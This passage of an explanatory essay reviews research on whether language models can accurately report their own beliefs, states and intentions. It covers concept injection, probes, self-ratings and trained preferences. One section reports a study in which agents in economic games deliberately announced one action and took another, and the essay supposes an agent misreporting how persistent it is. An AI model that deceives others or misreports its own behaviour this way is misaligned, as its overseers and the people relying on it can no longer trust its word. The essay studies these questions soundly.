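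Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment on reports about belief. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had given models a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, that conflicted with their existing knowledge. They used the models' internal states to measure how strongly the true and false answers each prevailed, and sorted the results into three groups. They then showed a model 30 examples and asked it to predict the group for new cases. Gemma 3 27B predicted the correct group 48% of the time for the true answer and 42% of the time for the false one.

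Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before the model had processed them in context. It scored 57% and 50%. The comparison is uneven, because the classifier could learn from up to 450 examples, but it shows that a model could do well without any access to its beliefs. For example, how common the names are might predict which answer wins.

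### Inside the reports

Singh and colleagues asked for evidence about the mechanism that produces such reports. Zou, Sun and colleagues provide some in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026). They showed a model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked it to name the position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model had no text of its own to draw inferences from. On average, Gemma 3 12B named the right position 66% of the time, Qwen3 4B 54% and Llama 3.1 8B 44%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions.

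Zou and colleagues found that two small groups of attention heads govern the answers. The 32 gate heads they picked in each model, about 3% or 4% of all its heads, affect whether the model reports any position. One or two router heads in a later layer affect which position it reports.

To separate the two roles, Zou and colleagues copied the outputs of these heads from one run into another. When they replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with no injection, the model mostly stopped reporting a position, even though the router heads still carried the location. They also combined gate outputs from an injection at one word with router outputs from an injection at another. The models then named the router's word in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate's word in 3% to 5%.

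Zou and colleagues argue that this supports Lindsey's last condition, because the location reaches the answer only after another part of the network has affected whether the model reports it. But a burglar alarm can have one circuit that controls whether it rings and another that shows which window is open, without representing its own states. Singh and colleagues make a similar point with an imaginary program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large. Zou and colleagues' findings are good evidence for grounding, but weaker evidence that the model represents its own state.

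Zou and colleagues also injected random patterns of the same size, to test whether the models were just reacting to a disturbance. Gemma reported a position in 4.6% of these trials, compared with 6.7% with no injection. The other two models also reported a position about as often as with no injection, or less often. So these models responded to particular concepts and not to just any large change. The comparison is biased toward this conclusion, though, because the researchers had searched the vocabulary for the 300 concepts the models located best, but had not done a similar search for random patterns.

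Other results suggest that random patterns can be just as noticeable as meaningful concepts. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations throughout one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. OLMo 3 32B answered correctly 89.6% of the time under the best conditions. Half of the trials used random patterns, so even if the model located every concept, it must have located at least 79% of the random patterns. Zou and colleagues used a different model and task, but models clearly do not always report meaningful concepts more reliably than random patterns.

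Rubin and colleagues also trained a linear probe to locate the altered sentence. Early in OLMo's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model did no better than chance (11.1%). Information about a state can therefore be present in a model long before the model can report it. The probe scored 37.2% even on a network with random weights, because the injection leaves such an obvious trace. A model might therefore learn to report an injection without being able to report anything subtler, such as why it chose the time-zone function.

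In reply to the anomaly objection, Zou and colleagues argue that noticing an anomaly in one's own activations counts as introspection if it meets Lindsey's conditions. They are right by Lindsey's definition, but people usually ask an agent about ordinary states that arise as it works. A model that can detect an artificial disturbance may still be unable to report those ordinary states.

### Ratings that follow the question

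Researchers often ask models to rate their states with a number, and assume the number describes the state before they asked. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested this assumption for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They used eight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and 100 ten-turn conversations per model. After each reply, they asked questions such as how happy the model was right now, from 0 to 9, then removed the question and continued the conversation. They compared each rating with two readings from a probe for the same state, one taken during the reply and one just after the question.

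The ratings were weak evidence of the earlier state. In three of the four cases, the average rating rose over the conversation while the probe's reading fell. Even where the rating and the earlier reading were reliably related, the earlier reading explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings on average, compared with 13.6% for the reading taken after the question.

Asking the models about their feelings seems to have changed their internal state. The probe's reading typically moved about three standard deviations from where it was at the start of an ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far, so the models weren't reacting to talk of feelings in particular.

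Martorell and Bianchi also steered the models along each probe's direction, which changed the average ratings by 0.9 to 2.1 points. The ratings therefore depended partly on the states that the probes measured, but they were not specific enough to describe those states well. The rating for a state was most closely related to that state's probe in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. Models also gave related ratings when asked how the user felt.

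The relationship may look stronger after the question partly because the probe is then picking up the number the model is about to write. The models were also fairly small, and answered without reasoning first. Martorell and Bianchi did not test confidence ratings, which have the advantage that researchers can compare them with how often a model succeeds, but a similar effect could occur there. If asking the calendar agent how confident it is makes it reconsider its chances, its answer will describe its view after the question, which may differ from the view that led it to make the third edit.

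### Reports that arrive after the behaviour

Training can also change a model's behaviour before it changes how the model describes that behaviour. Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters. Each character had preferences, such as how much Gregor Samsa cares about the noise and price of a washing machine, but the model saw only pairs of options and which one the character preferred. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it weighed each feature and compared its answers with the weights implied by its choices.

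In a copy saved early in training, the model's choices already correlated well with the characters' preferences (0.82), but its reports correlated poorly with its own choices (0.25). In a later copy, the correlation between choices and the characters' preferences had risen only a little, to 0.92, while the correlation between reports and choices had risen to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences.

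The late improvement seems to depend on where the network stores what it has learned. When Atkinson and colleagues removed parts of the training layer by layer, they found that the later copy relied on layers 5 or 6 places earlier than the first copy did. They suggest that the preferences had moved to where existing mechanisms for putting things into words could use them. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a smaller model that had failed to report accurately, and its reports became much more accurate.

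They then looked for a sign of grounding that doesn't depend on reading the reports. They trained 32 pairs of models, each with an accurate and an inaccurate reporter, and measured how much each model used the same learned components for choosing and for reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical use, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. The two groups overlapped, so the measure can't show whether a particular model's report is grounded, and an accurate reporter with a low score might be right by luck.

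The setting is also simple, with five numerical preferences that belong to invented characters. When the researchers let the model reason before answering, the early gap largely disappeared, though they tried this on only one training run. Still, the result is a reason for caution when a developer trains an agent to persist, because the agent could learn to make twenty attempts while still telling its owner that it usually stops after three.

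### Reports of intention

Lindsey also tested whether models can tell what they meant to write. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's reply as though Claude had written it. When asked about it in the next turn, Claude said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations before the word appeared, Claude accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for it.

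The visible reply was the same in both cases, so Claude must have drawn on something in its earlier activations. This is some of the best evidence that a model's statement about an intention can depend on an internal state. The statement was also mistaken, since Claude had not chosen the word. And the supposed intention was to write a single word a moment earlier, which is very different from a decision to finish a repair.

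Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, studied intentions that agents stated before acting. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of six games from economics. In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, the players split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive meal, but everyone does better if all order the cheap one. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, heard their announcements, and then chose what to do.

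No model was consistently honest or dishonest. When all five players were GPT-5.2, they broke their announcements 96.7% of the time in the Diner's Dilemma but 15.3% of the time in a game where everyone's reward depends on the player who makes the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in that game, but did so 61.9% of the time in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice. Not all of the broken announcements were selfish. Llama 4 Maverick agents usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one.

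In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, over 90% of the breaks were planned. The agent had written privately that it intended to say one thing and do another. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where only 4.5% of the breaks were planned. An agent that means to volunteer has a reason to change its mind when others offer, so a broken announcement in that game wasn't necessarily a lie.

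The private plans may not reveal what the agents really intended. Shi and colleagues caution that a plan is also text that a model generated, and may not reflect the process behind its choice. The planning prompt also raises doubt, because it asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say in public, which suggests that the two might differ. The final prompt then showed the agent its plan again and asked for its "ACTUAL" action, so an agent with no lasting intention could have matched its plan by reading it and continuing in the same way. Hiding the plan before the final choice would be a much better test of whether the intention lasted.

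An agent that trusted announcements could score poorly. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would. It averaged 0.02 points a round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Experience changed some agents' behaviour. Claude agents playing only with each other broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, but 6% in the second.

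### What an agent's word is worth

When the calendar agent says it believes the fault is in the time-zone function, its owner can reasonably expect it to act on that claim, at least if it is a capable model, because such models' stated probabilities predict their decisions well. This can be true even if the agent does not introspect in the strong sense. She has less reason to trust its explanation of how it came to believe this, because none of these experiments shows that models can reliably report the causes of their ordinary judgements. If the agent says "I'm confident", she can use that to help predict what it will do next, but she needs its record of past repairs to judge whether the next edit is likely to work.

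The statement "I will keep trying" is harder to treat as a report, because the agent may have no settled state for it to describe. Nobody has shown that models can predict whether they will persist over hours of work. But once written, the statement stays in the agent's context and may help the agent persist, much as an entry in a task file can, even if it described no internal state when the agent wrote it.

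The owner could find out which it is by deleting the sentence from some copies of the agent's record and leaving it in others. If the copies without it give up sooner, the sentence was helping to keep the agent going. If all the copies last equally long, something else sustains the effort, and the sentence may have been an accurate report of it or a lucky guess. She could then give the record without the sentence to a different model and ask how long the agent will continue. If that model's forecasts are as good as the agent's own, she gains nothing by asking the agent.
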